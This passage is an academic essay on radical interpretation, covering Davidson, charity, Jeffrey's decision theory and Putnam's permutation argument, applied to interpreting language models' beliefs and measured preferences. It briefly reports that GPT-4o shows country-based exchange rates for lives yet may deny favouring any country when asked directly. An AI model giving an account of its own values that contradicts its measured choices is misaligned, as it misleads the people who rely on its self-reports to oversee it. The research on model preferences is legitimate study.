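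Interpretations like this fail when the speaker meets something new. If he was tossing a coin, the interpreter can't use her predicate to predict whether he will apply it to a twenty-first object. If he uses the predicate for boats, a simple theory will predict his answer when the next boat comes in. So charity becomes a test if the interpretation must be simple and must predict new cases. An interpreter who passes it has discovered that the sentences the speaker accepts change in an orderly way as the world changes. To conclude that he also means what she says he means, she needs a reason to rule out other theories that predict he will accept the same sentences.

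*Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* separates Davidson's project of building a theory of meaning for a language from his more ambitious project of explaining how behaviour, described in neutral terms, can confirm such a theory. It concludes that the radical interpreter cannot reach her goal with the evidence Davidson allows. The German example gives some idea of the difficulty. Kurt's willingness to accept "Es regnet" varies with the rain, but also with everything that reliably accompanies rain where he lives, such as cloud overhead and drops on the window.

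The interpreter and the speaker might also agree and both be wrong. Davidson answered this worry in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" by imagining an interpreter who knows everything. If she used the same method, she would find that the speaker agrees with her on most things, and since all her opinions are true, most of his must be too. The argument works only if an all-knowing interpreter would have to use Davidson's method and could succeed with it. A critic who doubts that charity leads to the right interpretation of Kurt has no reason to grant this.

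Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to temperature scales goes with a view of meaning that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as follows: meaning is the structure that all successful interpretations share. Celsius and Fahrenheit also share a structure. Rooms at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. On both scales the second gap is twice the first, so that ratio belongs to the temperatures themselves. But 20 is twice 10, whereas 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" has no meaning until we choose a scale.

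If two interpretations of the companion pass every test but disagree about whether he is wrong, as with the emeralds, then on Davidson's view "He is mistaken about the boat" has the same status as "twice as hot". That may be easy to accept when he is only admiring the view. It is harder when a harbour pilot has a belief about which channel is deep, because we normally think a pilot is either wrong about the channel or not. Davidson could answer that the pilot's steering and soundings would rule out one interpretation. That is probably true of most practical beliefs, and it means the comparison applies only where no such evidence is available.

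### Languages that nobody could translate

If charity is a condition of understanding anyone, an interpreter could never find a speaker whose beliefs and concepts were completely unlike hers. Davidson went further and concluded that the idea of such a speaker makes no sense. He was arguing against the claim that people may have different conceptual schemes, or ways of dividing up reality, that cannot be translated into each other. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had made a similar claim about Hopi and English, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had made one about physics before and after a scientific revolution. Davidson remarked that Whorf had used English to convey what his sample Hopi sentences meant.

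Davidson treated a conceptual scheme as a language, or a set of languages that translate into one another. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language of which we can translate no significant part. To recognize it as a language, we would need a test that does not depend on translation, and Davidson examined two proposals for one.

On one view, a language is whatever organizes the world or experience. Davidson replied that a person can organize a closet only by arranging the things inside it, and likewise a language can organize the world only if the world contains separate objects to sort. If we can say which objects an alien language sorts, we already share with its speakers a way of telling one object from another, and we can begin to translate.

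The other proposal is that a language must fit the evidence of the senses. Davidson included all possible evidence, past and future, and argued that for a theory, fitting all of it just means being true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but impossible to translate. He thought we don't understand this description, because Tarski's account explains truth for a language by pairing its sentences with translations into our own.

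Davidson also considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English and speakers of Saturnian can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

Davidson's argument relies mainly on Tarski's account of truth, which may not be strong enough to support it. Tarski's account specifies what a theory of truth has to look like when we state it in our own language, but that doesn't prove that nothing is true in languages we can't translate. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not translate our discussions of general relativity, and one of them who followed Davidson's reasoning would wrongly conclude that there was nothing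 there to understand. These people could translate much of our everyday talk, so the failure isn't total, but the case still casts doubt on the idea that our ability to translate sets the limit on what others can think. The same doubt arises over whether game-playing programs have concepts humans can't express.

Davidson held that when translation fails only in places, we can describe the failure only against a background of successful translation, and no clear line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in opinion. He therefore refused to say that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, arguing that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same.

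Part of Davidson's argument is useful whatever we conclude about alien schemes. He imagined himself as a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to talk about states of the body instead of feelings and intentions. If a citizen adopts the new phrases, the minister can't tell from this whether the man has changed how he thinks, because the man may use them exactly as he used the old ones. Keeping the old words wouldn't show that his thinking had stayed the same, either.

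### Interpreting language models

Interpretationists hold that charity is part of what belief is, as well as how we find out about it. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026) traces the approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

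On a pure version of the view, it is enough that the behaviour fits. Supplemented versions add a condition, such as one on how the system produces its behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length and looks up each reply. Its answers would be as easy to interpret as a person's, so a pure interpretationist has to grant it beliefs. Someone who also requires the system to work out its replies can refuse.

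Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), apply interpretationism to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a stored memory and the ability to act. Their examples include characters in a simulated town who record observations and plans in English. One character plans a Valentine's Day party at a café, and others hear about it and turn up. An interpreter can use these characters' actions as evidence, as well as their sentences. If a character's memory gives the time of the party as five o'clock and the character arrives at five, this supports reading "five o'clock" in the ordinary way.

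The word "café" is harder to interpret. The character's belief that there is a café nearby is true if the word refers to a location in the program, but false if it refers to a place where people drink coffee, since the simulation contains no coffee. The principle of charity supports the first reading. But the model learned the word from people writing about real cafés, so a theory that ties content to learning may support the second. An interpreter who reads the memory file as plain English overlooks this choice.

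In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of several leading theories, including causal and structural ones. They leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for beliefs and desires, which is what an interpretationist needs to know. In their argument, a representation gets its content from its relations to the world or to other representations, so an interpreter doesn't have to fix that content by reading the model's sentences charitably. They would still need to connect the representations to the sentences to say which beliefs the model was expressing.

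Davidson might have rejected the whole exercise. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he concluded from the constraints on a successful interpreter that only creatures in communication with others can think. It is unclear whether exchanging text with users would count as communication. Grandy's principle is also hard to apply, because an interpreter who asks what she would believe in the model's position has to imagine having read an enormous amount of text without ever having seen anything.

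Chalmers avoids some of these disputes with the weaker notion of a quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p, whether or not it really believes p. DeVita quotes his claim that quasi-beliefs can still play some of the key roles of beliefs in explaining behaviour. They require neither consciousness nor a human kind of psychology.

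The word "quasi" weakens the attitude but doesn't change its content, p. Suppose a chatbot looks at a photograph of a ketch and calls it a yawl. It may quasi-believe that the boat is a yawl, or it may quasi-believe that the boat is a ketch and use "yawl" for ketches. To tell which, an interpreter needs the same tests she would use on a human companion, and the same assumptions about what "mast" and "rudder" mean. If the chatbot learned from ordinary English, that is some reason to think it uses most words in the ordinary way. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have taken up the further question of whether this is enough to make its words refer to anything.

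DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states too freely. We could explain what a robot vacuum cleaner does by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust, but he thinks this would misdescribe what happens inside it. People evolved to read the minds of creatures with brains like their own, and he argues that a fluent chatbot triggers this ability where it doesn't apply. He adds that philosophers disagree about what belief and desire are even in humans, so using these words for machines spreads the confusion. He thinks the notion of quasi-belief has little substance, and worries that someone who looks only for quasi-beliefs will miss computational states that have no human counterpart.

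An interpretationist will not accept the vacuum cleaner example. She thinks that wanting something consists in being interpretable as wanting it, so she will ask what further fact the description gets wrong. To answer her, DeVita needs an independent account of desire, and he says that no agreed account exists. His objection works better as practical advice, because if a term carries assumptions about brains and feelings, readers may apply them to the machine.

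He proposes replacing beliefs with neutral states, which he represents in "cognitive graphs". A question such as "What color is the sky?" picks out a set of possible worlds, one for each possible answer. The system compares these worlds with its stored information and produces an output. If it gives a single correct answer, it is in a K-state, which resembles knowledge. If it attaches degrees of certainty to its answers, it is in a B-state, which resembles belief. If it ranks its answers by some goal, it is in a D-state, which resembles desire.

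The graphs contain no psychological words, but they depend on the sentences already having a particular content. DeVita describes the possible worlds as containing colour words, with "blue" and its synonyms as the correct answers. But words belong to a language, and a possible world is a way things might be, so we need a content assignment to connect them. DeVita might find one in his reply to a different objection, where he says that a model's words can refer because of how people have used them, even if the model intends nothing. On that account, when a chatbot calls a ketch a yawl, its sentence means that the boat is a yawl, and so is false, even if everything else the chatbot does with "yawl" would fit ketches.

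## An agent known by which sentences it prefers true

Davidson's interpreter of Kurt starts from the sentences Kurt holds true, but Davidson came to think that this evidence was not enough. Much of what a doctor means by "infection" depends on what she counts as a sign of one. An interpreter can learn this only by seeing how her confidence in one sentence changes with her confidence in another, which a yes or no doesn't show. Assent also has no direct connection with action. Davidson had worked on decision theory early in his career. He held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that we explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping the switch will turn on the light.

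Davidson therefore looked for evidence that depends on belief, desire and meaning together. He first published his proposal in 1980, and a later version appears in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*. The interpreter observes that an agent prefers one sentence true rather than another. He thought she could find this out before she understood either sentence. She then has to work out the agent's credences, desires and meanings from how the agent ranks sentences and what in the world causes that ranking.

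### Measuring belief without bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how to measure a person's credences and desires from their preferences among gambles, such as winning a horse if a coin lands heads. But we have to describe a gamble in words, and the method works only if the person understands those words as we do. Davidson remarked that experimenters usually assume this, and that their results had repeatedly cast doubt on it.

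Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* derives an agent's credences and desires from the agent's preferences about which propositions are true, without using gambles. Davidson kept Jeffrey's mathematics but replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand.

Let P(s) be the agent's credence in the sentence s, and let des(s) be its desirability, or how much he would welcome its being true. Suppose he gives no credence to s and t both being true, and some credence to at least one of them. Jeffrey's formula is then

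des(s or t) = [P(s) × des(s) + P(t) × des(t)] / [P(s) + P(t)].

If two sentences can't both be true, the desirability of their disjunction is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by credence. If a football fan values a win at 4 and a draw at 0, and thinks a draw is three times as likely as a win, "We'll win or draw" has a desirability of 1.

Now let t be "not s". "s or not s" is a tautology, which is true whatever happens, so the agent has no reason to welcome or regret it. Jeffrey sets its desirability at 0. Since the credences in s and "not s" add up to 1,

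0 = P(s) × des(s) + (1 − P(s)) × des(not s),

which gives

P(s) = des(not s) / (des(not s) − des(s)).

If des(s) = 2 and des(not s) = −1, then P(s) = −1/(−1 − 2) = 1/3. The good outcome is twice as far above 0 as the bad one is below it, so the two balance only if the agent thinks the bad one is twice as likely as the good one.

The interpreter can compare an agent's credences even if she knows only the order in which he ranks sentences. Suppose he ranks s and t equally, puts both above a tautology, and ranks "not s" above "not t". Then he has less credence in s than in t. For example, if the tautology is at 0, s and t are both at 2, "not s" is at −1 and "not t" is at −2, his credences in s and t are 1/3 and 1/2. With enough sentences, she can build a scale from such comparisons.

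### Finding the word for "not both"

The interpreter can't apply the formula until she knows which of the agent's expressions mean "or" and "not". Davidson solved this by looking for an expression that means "not both", which logicians write as a stroke. We can use it to define "not", "and", "or" and every other truth-functional connective. "s|s" means "not s", so "t|(t|t)" means that t and "not t" are not both true, which is a tautology.

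The interpreter takes an expression that joins two sentences into one, supposes that it is the stroke, and checks that guess against the agent's preferences. Because a sentence and its negation average out at 0, they can't both rank above a tautology or both below it. So whenever s ranks above t|(t|t), s|s must not rank above it, and whenever s ranks below it, s|s must not rank below it. Davidson also required that s|s and t|t differ in rank for at least one pair of sentences.

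This was his third attempt, according to Rabinowicz in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*. In the version published in 1980, he tried to identify "neither … nor" using the rule that if s ranks above t, then "not t" ranks above "not s". This rule can fail. For example, if s is at 2 and "not s" at −1, while t is at 1.5 and "not t" at −1.5, then s ranks above t, but "not s" also ranks above "not t".

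In an unpublished lecture in Oslo in 1979, Davidson tried "either … or … but not both". He assumed that such a sentence never ranks above both its parts or below both, but the logician Stig Kanger showed him that it can. Rabinowicz gives an example with three equally likely possibilities, C, D and E, exactly one of which is true, and gives them values of 0, 2 and 3. "C or D" is then worth 1 and "C or E" is worth 1.5. Joining these two with "either … or … but not both" gives a sentence that is true only if D or E is true, so it is worth 2.5, more than either part.

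Even the final test has to be amended, because "neither … nor" passes it. If "|" means "neither … nor", t|(t|t) is a contradiction, which has no place in the ranking, so the interpreter has nothing to compare. Rabinowicz excludes this case by requiring some sentence to rank at least as high as t|(t|t). He also points out that "it is improbable that both" might pass. Evidence about which sentences the agent holds true would rule that out, but Davidson had decided to rely on preferences alone.

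The test also assumes that the agent's preferences follow Jeffrey's weighted average. An agent might instead rank each sentence by the worst outcome it allows, and the interpreter can't check whether it does until she has identified the connectives. Rabinowicz thinks she can reasonably guess that she has found "not both", continue, and drop the guess if the rest of the preferences don't fit.

### How exact the numbers are

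The credence of 1/3 came from desirabilities of 2 and −1, but other numbers fit the same ranking. Choose a number k such that 1 + k × des(s) is positive for every sentence s, and define

P*(s) = P(s) × (1 + k × des(s)) and des*(s) = des(s) / (1 + k × des(s)).

The new numbers satisfy Jeffrey's formula and rank the sentences in the same order as before. With k = 1/4, the agent's credence in s rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the desirabilities of s and "not s" become 4/3 and −4/3. We can't tell from his preferences whether he thinks s has one chance in three and matters a lot if true, or has an even chance and matters less.

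If he ranks nothing above 3 or below −2, his credence in s could be anywhere between 1/9 and 2/3. If there is no limit to how good or bad things can be for him, k has to be 0 and his preferences determine his credences exactly. Davidson was content with the looser result. He compared the trade-off between credences and desires to the way an interpreter can attribute different meanings to someone if she also attributes different beliefs to him.

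Rabinowicz raises a more serious difficulty. The theorem behind Jeffrey's method assumes that for every consistent proposition there is a stronger consistent one, and that any set of propositions, even an infinite one, has a conjunction that is itself a proposition. Human languages have at most countably many sentences, and no such language can meet both conditions. An interpreter might still get approximate numbers, but someone would have to prove it, and Rabinowicz notes that Davidson never took up the problem.

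### What the ranking leaves open

Suppose the interpreter has identified "not" and "and", and has numbers for two other sentences, K and L. She can still interpret them in more than one way.

| Sentence | Desirability | Credence | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1/3 | The coffee is ready | The post has come |
| Not K | −1 | 2/3 | The coffee isn't ready | The post hasn't come |
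| L | 1 | 1/2 | The post has come | The coffee is ready |
| Not L | −1 | 1/2 | The post hasn't come | The coffee isn't ready |
| K and L | 3 | 1/6 | Both | Both |

On interpretation 1, the agent doubts that the coffee is ready and would be very pleased if it were. On interpretation 2, he thinks it as likely as not and cares less. Jeffrey's formula can't be used to choose between them because it uses only the numbers attached to the sentences, which are the same on both interpretations. This is the same problem as with h = b(c(s)), except that the interpreter now adjusts desires as well as credences.

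Ruth's visitor could reject an assignment that made her more confident of a conjunction than of one of its parts. Neither interpretation here has that fault. "K and L" means the same on both, and each gives it a lower credence than either conjunct. Requiring coherence rules out interpretations that break the logical connections between sentences, but any interpretation that keeps those connections can be made coherent by adjusting the agent's beliefs and desires.

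Davidson acknowledged that at this stage of his procedure "no complete sentence has yet been interpreted". The interpreter can identify more of the agent's logic by finding the expressions for "every", "some" and "is identical to". Someone who accepts "a = b" and "a is F" will generally accept "b is F", whatever F means. But to interpret K, she has to look at what causes the agent's credence in K to change. If it rises when the coffee is ready and falls when somebody finishes the pot, she has a reason to prefer interpretation 1.

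For sentences further from observation, she uses conditional credences, which are the agent's confidence in one sentence assuming another is true. Suppose his credence is 0.2 in M, 0.4 in N and 0.19 in both being true. His credence in N assuming M is then 0.19/0.2, or 0.95, and his credence in M assuming N is 0.19/0.4, or about 0.48. This makes sense if M means that it has rained and N means that the street is wet, because rain nearly always wets the street but a street can get wet in other ways. If the meanings were swapped, he would think that a wet street almost guarantees rain but that rain leaves the street dry about half the time.

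These beliefs would be strange but coherent. The interpreter applies charity in rejecting them, because she assumes that the agent knows roughly what rain does. So Davidson's method of deriving meanings from preferences still depends on charity and a shared environment. The interpreter uses the preferences to identify the logical words and to find the agent's degrees of belief, which she then interprets charitably.

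### Choices that language models make

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected rankings of this general kind from 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, though they took the meanings of the sentences for granted. They described 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they put each prompt to the model ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

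They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

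The choices fitted this scheme better as models got larger. A preference cycle occurs when a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples in the largest models. They also looked at uncertain outcomes and found that the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates' victories, weighted by their chances. Jeffrey's formula requires this weighted average for a disjunction of incompatible sentences.

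They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries by comparing the utilities of different numbers of lives in each. They found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that the model may deny favouring any country if asked directly. They concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options or put the questions after a long software task.

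### Whether the rankings are stable

Even large models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither", and averaged over both orders so that these answers counted as an even split. Their utility models predicted new choices better after this averaging, as we would expect if they were right. But averaging would also help if the model had a mild preference that was overridden by a stronger habit of answering "A".

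*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a 2026 paper, tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. It argues that a model whose choice flips with the order or labels of the options is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference. Most models gave nearly the same answers under different labels at the time horizons the paper used as reference points, but changing the order had more effect. Changing the scenario's framing could shift the choices of different model families in opposite directions.

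Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a model has a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight models pairs of items from sets of 50 and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. In one set of choices, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

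Cycles like this can come from mixing several consistent rankings. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the order A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. Describing Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Qwen 2.5 14B's choices about city populations also took about three, though those answers are closer to expressing belief than taste.

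Their statistical test checks a condition that any single ranking must meet if the same kind of random noise affects every item. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this condition even when the wording and order stayed fixed. Chawla and colleagues count the method in *Utility Engineering* among those their result challenges, but that method allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Then A beats B 84% of the time but beats C only 75% of the time, which breaks the condition even though there is just one ranking. Unequal noise cannot produce genuine majority cycles, like the one with the athlete, so those are harder to explain away.

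*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports film rankings from eight models. In the four large models, the rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 when the question was reworded but kept a similar sense, and at about 0.3 when it asked for a recommendation to a general audience. A critic with settled tastes would also answer "Which film is better?" and "Which film would most people enjoy?" differently. We can call a model's two rankings inconsistent only if we assume that it understood both questions as asking the same thing.

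### Whether a chosen outcome is wanted

Davidson valued preferences partly because they connect sentences with action. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that connection. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, and the utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

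Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because when Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal stressing the importance of the competition, the judges preferred the work it produced 76.8% of the time.

A defender of the fitted utilities could say that a model wants the outcome but doesn't believe the sponsor will pay for it. This is another case where an interpreter keeps the desire it attributed by adjusting a belief. Another result counts against this explanation. When the sponsor's money would go to something harmful, the judges preferred the work to work done with no sponsor mentioned only 40.5% of the time. If the models had disbelieved the promises, the harmful ones should have made no difference either. But training may have made models respond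 poorly to harmful wording, whether or not they believe anything will follow from it.

The choices may therefore show which outcome a model picks when asked, but not what it will work for. This matters because an interpreter has to work out how the model understands the question as well as the outcomes. A model might answer "A" to report what it would welcome, what a decent person would choose, or which description sounds better, and any of these could produce a consistent ranking.

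### What consistent choices say about content

The number of cycles depends only on which sentences a model chooses, not on what those sentences mean. If we swapped the meanings of "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a horse", we would attribute different desires to the model but find the same number of cycles. Interpreting the exchange rates, however, does depend on meaning. The claim that GPT-4o values Japanese lives more than American ones is true only if "Japan" and "the United States" have their ordinary meanings for it.

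Besides consistency, *Utility Engineering* reports results that are stable across languages, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on particular English words. Translations of the same sentence must have something in common for the model, but the results don't show what it is.

Mazeika and colleagues also built 20 small scenarios in which one situation makes a good or bad ending more likely. For example, working hard makes a promotion more likely. In larger models, the utilities of the situations fitted the chances of reaching each ending. When they made the chances unrealistic, so that hard work made a promotion less likely, the fit was much worse. Like the example of rain and the wet street, this counts against interpretations that swap meanings at random. The model's choices match what we know about work and promotion only if its sentences have something like their usual meanings.

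However, a model could learn these connections from text in which people describe work and promotion. The experiments in *Utility Engineering* varied the sentences in the prompt, but nobody checked whether a change in the world changed the model's choices. Davidson's interpreter can test whether K is about the coffee by watching whether the agent's confidence in K changes as the pot fills, but the prompts offered no comparable test for "kayak".

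## Cats and cherries

The permutation argument changes what every word refers to at once, so that the changes cancel out and none of a model's remarks reveals them. If an interpreter swapped only the meanings of "kayak" and "horse", the model's remarks about paddles and saddles would soon reveal the swap. The best-known version of the argument is in Hilary Putnam's *Reason, truth and history* (1981). *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) lists earlier versions from 1964 by Quine and by Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory Davidson borrowed, and one from 1979 by Davidson.

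Quine's version uses what he called a proxy function, a rule that gives each object a stand-in. For this argument, no two objects may share a stand-in. In one of Quine's examples, the stand-in for a physical object is the rest of the universe. "Rover" then refers to everything except Rover, and "is a dog" applies to anything that consists of the universe minus one dog, so "Rover is a dog" is still true. A permutation is a proxy function whose stand-ins are the original objects in a different order.

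### Three objects, one name and two predicates

Let f be a permutation, so that f(x) is the stand-in for x. The new interpretation follows two rules.

- If a name ordinarily refers to x, it now refers to f(x).
- A predicate now applies to f(x) exactly when it ordinarily applies to x. A two-place predicate such as "is on" now holds of f(x) and f(y) exactly when it ordinarily holds of x and y.

Take a world that contains only a cat, a mat and a cherry. The cat is on the mat, and both are soft, but the cherry is hard. The language has the name "Tibbles" and the predicates "is soft" and "is on". Let f send the cat to the cherry, the cherry to the mat and the mat to the cat.

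| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | The cat | The cherry |
| "is soft" | Applies to the cat and the mat | Applies to the cherry and the cat |
| "is on" | Holds of the cat and the mat, in that order | Holds of the cherry and the cat, in that order |

Here is how five sentences fare.

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
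| "Tibbles is soft" | True | True |
| "Tibbles is on something soft" | True, because of the mat | True, because of the cat |
| "Tibbles is on Tibbles" | False | False |
| "Everything is soft" | False, because of the cherry | False, because of the mat |
| "Exactly two things are soft" | True | True |

Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value. If "Tibbles" ordinarily refers to x, it refers to f(x) on the new interpretation, so "Tibbles is soft" is now true exactly when "is soft" now applies to f(x). By the second rule, that happens exactly when "is soft" ordinarily applies to x. "Not", "and" and "or" only combine truth values, so they make no difference. "Everything" and "something" still range over the same three objects, and whenever an object makes a sentence true or false on the ordinary interpretation, its stand-in does the same on the new one.

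"Is identical to" doesn't change either, because no two objects share a stand-in. Davidson's interpreter can therefore identify all the logical words from an agent's preferences without ruling out any permutation. Williams mentions that Alfred Tarski proposed defining the logical words as the ones that no permutation affects.

### Other possible situations

Matching truth values is a weak test, because an interpreter could also pass it by taking "is soft" to mean "is a cherry or a cat", which is true of the right two objects. But "Tibbles is soft" would then mean that the cherry is a cherry or a cat, which is bound to be true. If the cat rolled in mud and dried stiff, a speaker would stop accepting the sentence, and the interpretation would fail, as "grass is green" failed for "Schnee ist weiss".

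Putnam designed his best-known example so that it would still work under changes like this. He kept the usual interpretation of "is on" and reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that what they apply to depends on the situation.

- If some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words apply to what they ordinarily do.
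- If no cat is on a mat, "mat" applies to quarks. Nothing can sit on a quark.

Under this reinterpretation, "A cat is on a mat" is true in the first two situations and false in the third, just as it is with its ordinary meaning. Since there actually are cats on mats and cherries on trees, the reinterpreted "cat" refers to cherries.

We can also make the three-object example pass. We let "is soft" apply to f(x), in each possible situation, exactly when x is soft in that situation. "Tibbles" still refers to the cherry, but "Tibbles is soft" is now true in just the situations where the cat is soft. Williams illustrates this with a permutation that swaps a man called Billy with the Taj Mahal and leaves everything else in place. "Billy is running" is then about the Taj Mahal, and "is running" applies to the Taj Mahal whenever Billy runs. He proves that the method works for a rich language that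 includes tenses, "necessarily" and words like "I".

If a belief's content is just its truth conditions, the two interpretations agree on what a speaker believes and disagree only about what her words refer to. The same is true of the rabbit and its undetached parts.

That will not satisfy someone who thinks a belief also has a subject matter. On this view, the content of "Tibbles is soft" is made up of a particular object and property, so a belief about a cat differs from one about a cherry, even if the two could never differ in truth value. If the interpreter's evidence specified these objects and properties, she could reject the permuted interpretation at once. But Lewis and Davidson gave their interpreters only truth conditions to work with, and Williams points out that somebody would have to explain where the finer evidence comes from.

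### Why more sentences don't help

Hearing more from the speaker doesn't rule out the reinterpretation. Suppose Ruth adds that cats have whiskers, that cherries have stones and that no cat is a cherry. The interpreter can use f to reinterpret each new word in the same way as the old ones. "No cat is a cherry" remains true, because no cat has the same stand-in as a cherry. Greater coherence wouldn't help the interpreter choose between the two interpretations either, because Ruth's sentences are consistent with each other, and support each other, to the same extent on both.

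Jody Azzouni likewise argues that what Putnam called theoretical constraints, usually a set of sentences with fixed truth values, do little by themselves to fix reference.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought the trouble went further. He began with a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, and so makes "Jack the Ripper" refer to whoever did them. This works because the detective's other words already refer to something. Lewis used the name "global descriptivism" for the view that all words work in the same way, by referring to whatever would make the speaker's whole theory of the world true. He objected that almost any world can make almost any theory true.

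Suppose there are only three things, a cat called Tibbles, a mat and a cherry, and a speaker says, "Exactly one thing is soft, and Tibbles isn't soft." Both parts are false on the ordinary interpretation, but they are true if "Tibbles" refers to the mat and "is soft" applies only to the cherry. If words can be reinterpreted this freely, a consistent speaker can be wrong only about how many things there are. "There are four things," for example, is false whatever the names refer to.

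Global descriptivism is like charity with every other constraint removed, and it makes a false theory almost impossible. Putnam used this result against metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam didn't accept the radical indeterminacy himself but took it to reduce the realist's position to absurdity. Lewis, a realist, concluded from the same result that something besides the truth of our theories must constrain reference.

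### "Just more theory"

Causation is the obvious candidate. The cat has prompted most of Ruth's uses of "Tibbles", and the cherry has prompted none. Causal theories of reference build on facts like this.

Putnam replied that a causal theory is just more theory. Suppose Ruth accepts the causal theory and says, "'Tibbles' refers to whatever causes me to say 'Tibbles'." The permutation changes what "refers" and "causes" apply to, along with everything else, so her sentence is also true on the new interpretation, where "Tibbles" still refers to the cherry.

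Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood the constraint. It requires "Tibbles" to refer to what actually causes Ruth to say the name, rather than requiring an interpretation to make her sentence about causes true. The cherry doesn't cause her to say the name, so the constraint rules it out as the referent.

Lewis admitted that this answer will not win the argument. A sceptic can ask how the word "causes" in his answer came to refer to causation. If Lewis replies that causation fixed its reference, he begs the question, and if he replies in any other way, the sceptic can ask the same thing about his new words. Lewis thought that someone in this position might still have given the correct account, in words that get their reference from the constraint they describe.

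Putnam's reply depends on the idea that we decide what our words refer to. If a constraint on reference holds only because we have adopted it, we must have adopted it by thinking or saying something, and any permutation can reinterpret what we think or say. Putnam wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". Lewis rejected this, and so must anyone who wants a causal constraint to work.

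Putnam's reply is less of a problem for Ruth's visitor than for Ruth. The visitor already has a word for causes, and can use it to find out whether cats or cherries prompt Ruth to say "Tibbles". A sceptic could apply the permutation to the visitor's language as well, but then both of them would use "Tibbles" for the cherry, and they would still mean the same thing. The sceptic's doubt is about how anyone's words refer to things in the world, which is a different question from whether two people's words match.

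### Natural properties

Lewis took his constraint from G. H. Merrill's suggestion about the things words refer to. Most collections of objects are miscellaneous, such as a sparrow, some coffee and a left shoe, but a few have members that really are alike. Lewis held that words refer to these more natural collections unless there is a good reason for them not to. He didn't think causation was the constraint he needed, because he preferred to put causal facts into the descriptions that speakers associate with their words.

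Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis ranked the silver things above the metal things, the metal things above the green things, and the green things above the "grue" things. "Grue" is a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these.

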